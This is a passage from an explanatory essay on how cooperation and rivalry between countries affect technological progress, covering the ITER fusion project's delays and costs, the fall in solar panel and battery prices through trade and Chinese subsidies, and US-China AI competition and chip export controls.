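Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev resolved at their first summit, in Geneva in 1985, to develop fusion "for the benefit of all mankind", as Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* recounts. Europe and Japan joined, and design work began in 1987. The first full design would have cost about €10 billion, and the United States withdrew in 1998 because of the price. By 2001 the remaining partners had halved the cost, mainly by making the machine smaller. The earlier design was meant to produce 1,500 megawatts from a plasma that kept burning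 without outside heating, while the new one was meant to produce 500 megawatts, ten times the power used to heat the plasma.

The United States returned in 2003, and China and South Korea joined. The partners were then deadlocked over the site for 18 months. Russia and China supported Cadarache, while the United States and South Korea supported Rokkasho in northern Japan. Japan accepted Cadarache in 2005 and in return received the right to nominate the project's first head, a share of Europe's contracts, and jointly funded research facilities in Japan. India joined soon afterwards, and the seven members signed a treaty in November 2006.

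Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's speech to the Moon landing, while ITER took 21 years from the 1985 Geneva summit just to reach a treaty. Fusion was scientifically much less mature than spaceflight had been in 1961. But all the leading fusion powers were also members of the project, so no government could tell its parliament that it had to hurry to beat another.

### Paying in parts

Europe, as host, bears 45.6% of ITER's construction cost, while Russia and the other five members bear about 9.1% each, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. The members make about 90% of their contributions in kind. By contrast, the members of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, mostly pay money into a common budget.

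In-kind contributions keep public money at home, as on the International Space Station, and give each member practice in making parts it would need for its own fusion power stations. The United States wrote this aim into its Energy Policy Act of 2005, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), required America's share of ITER's high-technology components to be at least proportionate to its payments.

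ITER's members shared even the production of superconducting wire for its magnets. Many of the magnets use niobium-tin, a superconductor (a material that carries current without resistance when very cold). Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes of niobium-tin wire a year, and ITER needed several hundred tonnes. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* reports that nine suppliers in six of the seven members delivered almost 700 tonnes in about eight years. A single supplier might have been cheaper, but sharing the work let six members learn how to make the wire.

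The in-kind system also makes ITER's total cost hard to determine. The members agreed at the start how much credit each part would earn, and a member receives that credit whatever it spends. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated the full cost at $65 billion, about three times ITER's own figure. When Pietro Barabaschi, who has led ITER since 2022, announced a new schedule in 2024, he would not give a total because the in-kind system made it too complex to calculate.

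### How the delays built up

Splitting the manufacture of matching parts between members caused the first difficulty. ITER's core consists of nine modules that fit together like slices of a cake. Each contains a section of the vacuum vessel from South Korea or Europe, heat shielding from South Korea, and two large magnets from Europe or Japan (ITER, 2025). South Korea made four of the 440-tonne vessel sections and Europe made five (presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School, 2026). Each maker therefore had to learn the work on four or five copies, instead of the nine a single maker would have had. The sections also had to match closely enough for engineers to weld them into one sealed ring. Europe's last section reached the site only in the autumn of 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026).

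Engineers found serious faults only after parts had arrived in France. They lowered the first module into place in May 2022. That year inspectors found that the pipes that cool the heat shields had cracks and that the edges of the vessel sections were the wrong shape for welding. Mugglehead reports that all nine sections had faults. ITER stopped assembling modules in September 2022.

The repairs were slow. Chemical corrosion had cracked the pipes, and engineers could not cut out the cracks, so they had to replace all the piping. Seven sets of shields went to India for repair, and South Korea made two new ones. Workers welded new metal onto the edges of the vessel sections and machined them back to the right shape. The installed module came out of the pit 14 months after it had gone in, according to ITER's *Sector module insertion*. The next successful installation was in April 2025, almost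 three years after the first.

Unlike a company, ITER has no single budget from which it can pay for repairs. Its central organisation has limited cash, and each member has its own agency that signs contracts with manufacturers. If the central organisation changes a design, it has to settle with the agencies whose contracts are affected and with the members who would have to pay. For example, replacing beryllium with tungsten on the wall that faces the plasma is likely to cost about $1 billion. American law also bars the United States from being liable for cost overruns on parts made by other members. So one member's savings cannot easily be used to help another that is late.

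Decisions must also go through the governing council. The treaty requires unanimity for the largest, such as the total budget, and the members try to settle most others by consensus. Barabaschi proposed the present schedule, which runs into the 2040s, in June 2024. In November the council endorsed its "overall approach" and asked for lower risks and costs, ITER (2024) reported. By June 2025 the project was working to the first phase of the plan, which runs only until the end of 2028, according to ITER (2025). The spending plan also stops in 2028, and even that spending still needed approval from the members' governments. Work has continued, so the slow approval has not yet delayed construction.

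### Successive schedules

Physics World and the Congressional Research Service give these dates and costs. The cost estimates cover different things, so they show the trend better than the exact increase.

| Plan | Start of operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design of 2001 and treaty of 2006 | 2016 | | €5 billion |
| Revisions of 2010 to 2012 | 2019, then 2020 | | About €15 billion |
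| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | $5.2 billion more |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | €5 billion more |

The nine-year move in ITER's start date, from 2025 to 2034, overstates the latest delay. The 2025 start was to be a brief test, which Barabaschi called "rather symbolic", of an unfinished machine. Engineers would then have shut the machine down to install much of the equipment needed for research, more of which will be in place for the 2034 start. Full plasma current is now due in 2036 and the use of deuterium and tritium in 2039, each four years later than previously planned. ITER does not expect to reach a gain of 10 until 2044.

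### Partnership, engineering and the pandemic

The deadlock over ITER's site arose entirely because several states were sharing the project, and it delayed the project by about a year and a half. Sharing is less clearly the cause of the 1998 to 2001 redesign, since a single government might also have refused to pay €10 billion.

Shared governance probably caused most of the delay in ITER's planned start from 2016 to 2025. The members agreed in 2006 which parts each would supply, but engineers did not finish the detailed design until 2010. In 2014 an independent review found the project in "a malaise" and recommended an overhaul of its management.

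The four years lost since 2016 had several causes. The pandemic disrupted suppliers and quality checks. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly over concerns about radiation shielding, a delay that any reactor in France could have faced. The faulty parts then halted module assembly for two years. Manufacturers on two continents had trouble with the vessel sections, which suggests that the sections were simply very hard to make. But a customer that paid for the parts itself would have had more power to inspect and reject them before they left the factory.

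National projects of this kind also run late. The United States finished the National Ignition Facility, which uses lasers to squeeze fusion fuel, in 2009, several years late and at about three times the original price. JET was a joint European project, yet its builders finished it in 1983 roughly on time and on budget. JET's partners had also argued for about two years over its site, but a central team then bought the parts with common funds. JET was a much simpler machine than ITER, but its record suggests that the in-kind system and a weak centre harmed ITER more than the number of partners did.

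ITER's recent record supports this. After Barabaschi reorganised the project and renegotiated major contracts, the time needed to assemble and install a module fell from 18 months to between six and eight. In 2024 and 2025 the project completed all its planned work for about 9% less than budgeted. The sixth module was installed almost six months early, according to ITER (2026). The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November 2026, and the last two should be in place by spring 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

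The treaty and the members have not changed, so better management can evidently achieve a good deal within the old structure. But the project faces an easier test now than in earlier years. Its managers are working to a schedule drawn up in 2024, after the faults were known. Many of the largest parts have arrived, and the central organisation directs their assembly itself. It still has to weld the nine vessel sections together and fit the chamber with 440 shield blocks and 54 units that remove heat and waste gas. Three members are making the parts for those units, and a fourth is assembling them.

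The council made no further changes to the schedule at its meeting in June 2026. ITER (2026) reported that the council welcomed the French regulator's decision to exempt the vacuum vessel from ordinary rules on pressure equipment, which should save time and money.

### Russia's place in ITER

Russia has stayed in ITER despite the European Union's sanctions over the invasion of Ukraine, and the project's rules do not allow members to expel one another. Russia has supplied one of the six large ring-shaped magnets and is making gyrotrons, devices that heat the plasma with microwaves. The 2024 schedule calls for at least 40 more gyrotrons than the original plan, and ITER is ordering them from Japan and Russia. As on the International Space Station, each side needs equipment that the other makes, and this has kept the partnership going through a war that ended most other scientific cooperation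 between Russia and the European Union.

### BEST and SPARC

BEST is a tokamak in Hefei, China. Construction began in 2023, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin, "yapay güneş" projesinde kritik aşamaya geçti*. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company founded in 2018 by researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is building SPARC. Both are far smaller than ITER, and neither will supply electricity to the grid.

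| | ITER | BEST | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gain | 10 | At least 1 | More than 1 |
| Planned fusion power | 500 megawatts | 20 to 200 megawatts | Up to about 140 megawatts |
| Magnetic field in the plasma | 5.3 tesla | 6.15 tesla | About 12 tesla |
| Planned start | 2034 | Late 2027 or early 2028 | 2027 |
| Progress in 2026 | Seven of nine core modules installed | More than half assembled | About 80% complete |

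SPARC can be small because its magnets are strong. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field can multiply the power by 16. SPARC's magnets use a newer superconducting tape that works at higher temperatures and in stronger fields than niobium-tin. Manufacturers could not make this tape in useful quantities when ITER's partners settled their design in 2001. A private company could build a new machine around the tape, but ITER's members had already divided up the magnets and begun making them, so switching would have meant renegotiating most of the project.

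The company has raised $4 billion in total, which must also pay for designing a power station in Virginia, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. SPARC is behind schedule, as the company once planned to have it running in 2025. At a trade show in January 2026, the company's marketing chief said the machine was roughly 70% complete and promised to switch it on in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). By late July the figure was 80%, and the chief executive gave no new date. At that rate SPARC would be finished in about autumn 2027, although such percentages are only a rough guide.

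BEST should be complete by the end of 2027 (Global Times, *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use*, 2026). By October 2026 its builders had installed four sections of the vacuum vessel and tested the first of the main magnets (Chen, *紧凑型聚变能实验装置项目园区交付使用*, 2026). They hope to use deuterium and tritium by the end of 2030, nine years before ITER.

Under the cautious version of BEST's research plan, the gain would be about 1.5, according to Centrum.cz's *Čínské umělé slunce BEST je smontované z poloviny*. Fusion would then supply a little under a quarter of the plasma's heating, compared with two-thirds in ITER at a gain of 10. BEST would also use more electricity than its fusion power could generate, although a Global Times headline gives 2030 as the target for "first electricity output".

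### What the rivals owe to ITER

Both rivals have benefited from ITER in different ways, with China gaining mostly industrial experience. The Hefei institute that is building BEST made one of ITER's ring-shaped magnets under contract to Europe, and a Chinese-led group of companies has been installing ITER's modules. European scientists helped to write BEST's research plan, so China's national machine is also partly a cooperative effort.

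SPARC gained more from published physics. Its designers used decades of results from tokamaks around the world, many of them from experiments that ITER's members ran to predict how ITER would behave. The design of the planned power station uses similar work. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) published five papers on the station's physics with 58 authors, most of them from universities. ITER has also opened some of its software and documents to private companies, and in 2025 the first company joined the group where physicists from ITER's members compare results.

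SPARC's closest predecessor, however, was an American national machine, MIT's Alcator C-Mod. Graziano (2026) reports in *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power* that C-Mod set a record for plasma pressure on 30 September 2016, its last day of experiments, and that this result helped lead to Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), the company building SPARC. The government had stopped funding C-Mod partly because ITER was taking a growing share of the American fusion budget. That share was about 30% in 2024. International cooperation therefore gave SPARC much of its physics, but it also helped close the laboratory that the company's founders came from.

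### Has the fusion race brought progress or money?

Politicians, investors and journalists now often describe fusion as a race between China and the United States. Commonwealth Fusion Systems says the $4 billion it has raised is about 30% of all the capital raised by fusion companies, which implies a total of around $13 billion. Power Magazine estimates Chinese public and state-directed investment at $6.5 billion to $13 billion.

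Construction of SPARC and BEST has also progressed. If current schedules hold, one of them will produce more fusion power than its plasma absorbs several years before ITER first uses deuterium and tritium. But neither has yet made a plasma, and both schedules leave little time to deal with problems.

Rivalry between states probably does not deserve most of the credit either. SPARC became possible because of a new superconductor and private investors willing to take a risk, and Google has agreed to buy half the output of the first power station planned by SPARC's developer. Rivalry better explains BEST, a national project with state backing. But China also has a fast-growing demand for electricity and had been building tokamaks for decades, so it would probably have built a machine like BEST eventually anyway. Fear of falling behind may have brought the project forward by a few years.

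An early success at SPARC would still leave much of ITER's research to do. SPARC's pulses will last about ten seconds, while ITER's should last at least 400. Sibylle Günter, who directs Germany's Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, told Physics World in 2024 that no other project would study the problems as comprehensively as ITER in the foreseeable future.

The new machines provide some insurance, since SPARC's magnets could succeed or fail independently of ITER's. But all three are tokamaks, in which the plasma can suddenly escape control and damage the wall. If engineers cannot reliably prevent this, all three will suffer.

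European governments have responded to the competition mostly with plans. France announced a ten-year fusion strategy in November 2026, during a minister's visit to ITER, according to World Nuclear News' *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development* (2026). In December the European Commission proposed two pilot facilities for the early 2030s, which would spread the risk beyond tokamaks. One would use magnets and the other inertial confinement, the approach of the National Ignition Facility. So far the Commission has committed €77 million to a partnership with industry and expects interested member states to pay for the two facilities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap*.

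## Solar panels and batteries: open trade, industrial policy and tariffs

Solar panels have become more than 10,000 times cheaper since they first went on sale in 1957. Governments and companies in several countries each did part of the work that lowered the price, mostly for their own reasons and without a treaty or joint organisation like ITER's to direct them. Trade carried the results from one country to the next. China now makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. The United States is trying to keep Chinese panels out, and China has begun to restrict exports of the technology for making them.

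### From American laboratories to Chinese factories

In *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Nemet (2019) draws on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries and credits the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China, in that order. An American company's laboratory made the first practical solar cell in 1954. After the 1970s oil embargo, the United States spent $2 billion on solar power between 1975 and 1985, according to WPR.

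Japan also wanted to depend less on foreign oil. In 1994 it began to subsidise rooftop panels, with payments that fell to zero over ten years, so manufacturers knew what to expect. Germany copied many features of this scheme (Nemet, 2012, *Solar Photovoltaics*). From 2000, German law guaranteed a price for solar electricity, which quadrupled the market for panels. German firms also developed machines that automated panel manufacture.

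Australia trained many of the engineers behind China's solar industry. Zhengrong Shi, who had a doctorate from the University of New South Wales, co-founded Suntech in Wuxi, China, in 2001. The city government persuaded local enterprises to invest $6 million. Suntech assembled its first production line cheaply instead of buying a complete one, and by 2004, 72% of its sales were in Germany. It listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2005, and other Chinese firms followed. Green (2016) calculates in *Revisiting the history books* that the ten largest Chinese firms raised $7 billion on American exchanges between 2005 and 2010, while China's capacity to make solar cells grew about 100-fold. Green works at the university that trained Shi, so he has an interest in stressing Australia's role.

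This unplanned cooperation spread knowledge well, but nobody was responsible for continuing the work when one country lost interest. In Hear This Idea's *Greg Nemet on Technological Change and How Solar Became Cheap*, Nemet suggests that an earlier push could have saved about half of 35 lost years.

### The learning curve

Manufacturers tend to get better at making something as they make more of it. The learning curve describes this pattern:

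cost = *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Here *Q* is the total number of units made so far, *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast costs fall as *Q* grows. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), cutting it by a fixed share called the learning rate. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual roadmap, puts the rate at 26% for panel prices from 1976 to 2025.

Suppose the learning rate is 20%, meaning that each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost of a panel by 20%, and a single world market has brought that cost down to $80. If the market had been split into two equal halves, with no know-how passing between them, each would have made half as many panels. Each would therefore be one doubling behind, with a cost of $100, or 25% more. Solar power has been doubling about every three years, according to PV Tech, so at that pace each half would reach $80 about three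 years late.

Smaller markets lose more from a split: a country with an eighth of world output would be three doublings of cumulative production behind, and its panels would cost 95% more. A late split does less harm at first, because both sides keep what they learned together. If the world splits into two equal markets today and then makes as many panels as it has made so far, each half will have 1.5 times today's experience instead of twice. Its costs will be about 10% higher than in a united market, and the gap will approach 25% only as output keeps growing.

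The example assumes that rising output causes costs to fall. Costs have fallen for decades as output has grown, but Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) note in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that a simple downward trend over time predicts costs about as well as the learning curve does. If part of the decline would have happened regardless of output, splitting the market adds less to costs than the formula implies.

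The rate has not been constant either. It was 40.8% for 2006 to 2025 alone, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. Learning explains some of that, but recent prices also reflect a glut of factories and thin profits.

### What global trade saved

The main estimate of what a divided market would have cost comes from *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022). The paper fits a learning curve to panel prices in the United States, Germany and China from about 2006 to 2020. The curve also includes the price of polysilicon, the very pure silicon used in most solar cells, because a shortage could raise panel prices even while manufacturers were improving.

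They then imagined that each country had gradually switched to panels made at home over ten years. In the model, the experience that lowers a country's prices each year is:

home installations + (1 − *λ*) × foreign installations

The value of *λ* rises from 0.1 in the first year to 1 in the tenth, after which foreign installations teach the country nothing.

| | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
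| Learning rate | 26% | 20% | 33% |
| Panel price in 2020, per kilowatt | $424 | $357 | $250 |
| Price in 2020 with national markets | $877 | $652 | $387 |
| Savings from global trade, 2008 to 2020 | $24 billion | $7 billion | $36 billion |
| Extra price in 2030 if the switch began in 2020 | 22% to 30% | 19% to 25% | 19% to 25% |

The savings total $67 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $50 billion to $84 billion. China gained the most in dollars because it installed the most panels. American prices would have risen the most, to more than double their actual level.

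The projected effects for 2030 are smaller because the three countries already shared a great deal of experience by 2020. The lower figures are based on installation following recent trends, and the higher ones on installation growing fast enough to meet climate targets. Global trade would save the three countries $15 billion over the decade in the first case and $29 billion in the second.

The model keeps each country's learning rate fixed and uses world market prices for polysilicon. It does not separate out changes in subsidies or tariffs. It also assumes that countries would have installed just as many panels at the higher prices. Buyers would have installed fewer, which would have slowed learning further but also reduced the number of panels bought at those prices.

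Two other simplifications affect the estimated savings. Some of China's gains came from very large factories, which American and German companies might also have built if they had supplied their home markets, so the estimate may be too high. But the model also ignores the cost of moving whole supply chains home, which would make the estimate too low. The existence of savings is much more certain than their exact size.

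The study's slower case assumed 2,115 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide in 2030, but the world passed that level in 2024. By the end of 2025, panels sold for about $90 per kilowatt, less than the study projected for 2030 in any of the three countries, even with open trade. With more doublings of capacity, the countries had more shared learning to lose, so a split that began in 2020 would probably have cost more than the study projected.

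### What Chinese subsidies added

Trade spread cheap solar panels, and Chinese cities paid for much of the cost of building the factories that made them. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) used Chinese legal records to identify 78 solar subsidies in 43 of 358 cities by 2020. It compared each of these cities with a weighted mix of cities that never offered subsidies but whose solar industries had grown in the same way before the subsidies began.

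Subsidies raised solar patenting by 64% on average and increased output, exports and the number of firms. Because cities might simply have taken business from one another, the study put its estimates into a model of the whole Chinese economy. In that model, the subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices between 2004 and 2020. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens $1.65 in benefits, not counting environmental gains, although research subsidies would have cost less than production or installation subsidies for the same result.

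Baumgärtner and Farmer credit China with roughly half of the tenfold fall in solar costs after 2005, which is close to the estimate in *Ray of Hope?*. They also calculate that China accounts for only about 0.05% of the fall since 1957. That figure is so low because it measures the fall in absolute terms. Costs had already dropped 1,000-fold by 2005, and almost all of the absolute fall came while panels were still far too expensive for ordinary use.

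It is less clear whether this counts as rivalry between states. China's central government named solar a strategic industry in the early 2000s, but most of the early help came from city officials, who were competing with other Chinese cities because their promotion depended on local growth. IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China* dates Beijing's main intervention to the years after the 2009 financial crisis, when European governments cut their subsidies and China created a home market to save its manufacturers.

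The subsidies also depended on open trade for their effect. Suntech and its competitors grew by selling to Germany, and their factories could not have lowered American or German prices if those countries had kept the panels out. The savings from trade and the effect of the subsidies therefore overlap, and adding them together would count some of the savings twice.

The boom left China with far too many factories. At the end of 2025 the world could make about 1,460 gigawatts of panels a year, but manufacturers shipped only 706. Helveston and colleagues think very cheap silicon panels may also have driven out other designs, such as thin-film cells, before those could mature, but they point out that many industries settle on one design without government help. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues leave open whether China displaced solar industries elsewhere or helped them by spreading knowledge.

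### American tariffs and the search for other suppliers

The United States first put heavy duties on Chinese solar cells in 2012. China retaliated with duties on American polysilicon, and American producers lost their largest customers. The American share of world polysilicon production fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024, according to S&P Global. But cheap new Chinese plants would have hurt American producers even without the trade dispute.

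Panel production for the American market then moved from country to country. In 2023 the United States imported about 36 gigawatts of cells and panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, and in 2025 it put duties on all four. Imports from India, Indonesia and Laos had already grown from 0.7 gigawatts in 2022 to 6 gigawatts in 2024, according to SMM's *U.S. Solar Trade Barrier Net Tightens*. On 6 November 2026 the United States put duties on those three as well, some above 100% (McLoone, *Commerce Orders India, Indonesia, Laos Solar Cell Duties*, 2026).

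Since 4 December 2026, the United States has also set a minimum price of $0.38 per watt for imported panels. An importer who pays less owes the difference as duty, plus another 15%. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026) justifies the measures by citing the need for polysilicon in computer chips and for solar products in defence and AI.

Higher prices may not be enough to revive American polysilicon production. Wacker, a German company with a $2.5 billion plant in Tennessee, says the United States has too few factories that slice silicon into wafers, the next step in making a solar cell. Chipmakers cannot make up for the missing demand, because chips use only 2.4% of the world's polysilicon.

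Fear of depending on China has led to investment in more solar factories in India, but these also rely on Chinese suppliers. Singh (2026), in *China proposes ban on export of 12 solar manufacturing technologies*, reports that India could make about 120 gigawatts of panels a year in 2025 but wafers for only about 2 gigawatts. India imported between 70% and 100% of its manufacturing equipment. Such factories offer some protection against cuts in the supply of finished panels, but little against cuts in the supply of wafers or machines.

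### China's limits on technology

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 12 solar technologies, citing their use in aerospace and defence. The draft focuses on what a rival would need to make its own products, as US limits on sales of advanced chips to China do. It would ban exports of methods for making very thin wafers, some types of polysilicon, and cells that add a layer of perovskite, a newer material, to capture more sunlight. It would restrict exports of methods for making several advanced silicon cells already in mass production.

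The draft also covers key manufacturing equipment, which is unusual for China's list of controlled technologies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). It does not cover finished panels. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the controls were not yet in force by early December. However, exporters of the listed technologies already have to register their deals. In *China Proposes Tighter Solar Technology Export Controls* (2026), SMM expects the controls mainly to affect new factories abroad that need Chinese engineers and machines to reach full production.

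Lithium-ion batteries have a similar history. They came out of research in Britain, the United States and Japan, went on sale in Japan in 1991, and became cheap through mass production in China. In October 2025 China announced export controls on battery technology, materials and manufacturing equipment (pv magazine, *China imposes new export controls on lithium ion battery tech*, 2025), but suspended them for a year during a trade truce with the United States.

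### Prices and installation so far

American buyers already pay far more for solar panels than others do. In mid-November 2026, a standard Chinese panel cost $0.106 per watt before shipping (pv magazine, *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock*, 2026). Customers of one American distributor paid an average of $0.35 per watt in the third quarter (pv magazine, *US solar module inventories hit record as prices ease ahead of tariffs*, 2026), and new American orders now cost $0.40 or more (Joule Post, *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt*, 2026). Shipping and the distributor's margin explain part of the gap, but trade barriers very probably explain most of it. This immediate added cost is much larger than the 22% to 30% that Helveston and colleagues expected lost learning to add by 2030.

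These prices affect installation less than one might expect, because panels make up only 20% to 40% of the cost of most solar projects. Joule Post estimates that the new minimum price adds about $1,870 to a typical 10-kilowatt rooftop system. Its effect on American installation is not yet known, and importers built up record stocks before it began.

Elsewhere, cheap Chinese panels have spread quickly. Pakistan's imports of these panels rose from 3.5 gigawatts in 2022 to 16.6 gigawatts in 2024, and solar supplied about a quarter of its utility electricity in early 2025, according to BolNews' *China Export Curbs on Solar Tech*. Worldwide, countries installed up to 698 gigawatts of solar in 2025, 16% more than the year before (IEA PVPS, *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, 2026). In a growing number of countries, permits and grid connections now limit installation more than panel prices do,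 pv magazine reports.

Cheap batteries ease some of the grid problems by storing midday power for the evening. The price of battery packs for grid storage fell by 45% in 2025, to $70 per kilowatt-hour, and the world added 46% more battery capacity than in 2024.

China has also made its exports more expensive. It ended a tax rebate on exported panels in April 2026 and plans to do the same for batteries in January 2027. Solar exports fell by 9.5% in the first nine months of 2026, according to UA.News' *China’s solar equipment exports fell 6.4% in September* (2026). The end of the rebate probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because Pakistan's imports fell by 61% between January and May, and the rebate was still in place for three of those five months.

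So far, trade barriers have raised prices in the United States without stopping growth in the rest of the world. Most manufacturers still learn from a very large shared market. China's proposed controls could do more lasting damage to the pace of improvement, because they would restrict the knowledge and machines that have let countries build on each other's work. If other countries have to redevelop these methods themselves, the solar market will come much closer to the split one in the example, with China holding by far the larger share of the experience.

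## What American-Chinese rivalry does to the speed of AI

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI models. Politicians in Washington often call this a race, and since 2022 the United States has tried to stay ahead by restricting sales of its best AI chips to China. But most of the money for American AI comes from private investors and companies, which would have good reason to spend it even if China had no AI industry.

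### Who pays for AI

Private investment in American AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*, which summarises Stanford University's annual AI Index. That is roughly what the US government spent on the whole Apollo programme, in today's money. Spending is also growing quickly. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

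American private investment was more than 20 times the total that Chinese companies disclosed. The AI Index warns that this comparison probably understates Chinese spending, because some of the money comes from state-backed funds. The largest technology companies also pay for data centres from their profits. Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and four Chinese ones about $102 billion, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026).

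The AI boom also began with a commercial product. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its success drew in competitors in both countries, including DeepSeek, now one of China's leading developers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design before ChatGPT, and might otherwise have ended up working on self-driving cars. So at least one important Chinese company entered the field because an American company had shown that language models were worth pursuing, not because of a plan made in Beijing.

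Governments affect the pace of AI mostly by changing what companies can buy and what they are allowed to do. They can restrict access to chips, approve power stations and data centres, and make or withhold safety rules.

### The race argument in Washington

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The Manhattan Project was the secret government programme that built the first atomic bombs. As of 2026, private companies still build the leading American models.

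The commission's way of thinking has had more influence than its proposal. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan called "Winning the Race", which promised to remove regulations that stood in the way. The same day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and the power plants and lines that serve them. President Joe Biden had already ordered agencies that January to offer federal land for data centres.

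Faster permits could make a real difference, because American developers are short of electricity. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. The companies would have asked for this help anyway, but competition with China gave both administrations a national security reason to grant it.

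Officials also use China as an argument against regulation. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China’s AI runs on American chips*). In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The federal government already had few binding rules on AI development, so this argument has done more to prevent new rules than to remove existing ones.

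Some people who make the race argument would profit from the policies it supports. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. A financial interest does not make the argument insincere or wrong. The companies also disagree about which policies it supports. Anthropic wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has argued that such limits help its Chinese competitors.

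Popular versions of the argument often rely on weak evidence. Qian discusses several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, including the claim that China will win because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and extra power cannot make up for chips that China does not have.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

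There is little public evidence that China's leaders are trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed on AI the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A state that believed the first superintelligence would decide the balance of power would probably not allow this.

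In *China is scared of AI*, Chan (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers are more interested in secure supply chains and in getting businesses to use AI. Chinese developers, like American ones, are trying to use AI to build better AI, but they have less computing power and believe this process is still a long way from taking off. Chan thinks the government shares this view. The government also requires most new public models to pass a series of tests before release, which suggests that speed is not its only concern.

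Public statements cannot rule out a secret programme, and Chinese companies are certainly trying to catch up. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may start to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is doing so. For now, the Chinese state seems to be competing for independence from American technology rather than to be first.

### Chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Developers train AI models by running calculations on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. American export law still covers them because their design and manufacture depend on American technology. The Commerce Department can require a licence to sell them to China, and can refuse to grant one.

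| Date | What the United States changed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the most powerful AI chips and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed slower versions for China |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits to cover those versions | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need | Chinese chipmakers lost legal access to their main foreign suppliers |
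| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | Sales stopped, and the government reversed its decision in July |
| January 2026 | Agreed to consider licences for the H200, a much stronger chip | China steered buyers towards home-made chips |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote use of chips in other countries | Chinese developers began looking for other suppliers |

The first rule shows how hard such limits are to set. It applied to chips that were very fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed only the data exchange and sold the resulting chip in China as the H800. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that made it famous in January 2025. The 2023 rule dropped the data exchange criterion, but by then Chinese companies had bought many H800s.

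The 2026 decision on the H200, by contrast, allowed exports to China under certain conditions. An exporter has to show that American customers will not face a shortage, and its Chinese customer has to adopt procedures for complying with export law. ServerNews reports that the chips must also undergo independent testing in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that opposed the change, estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

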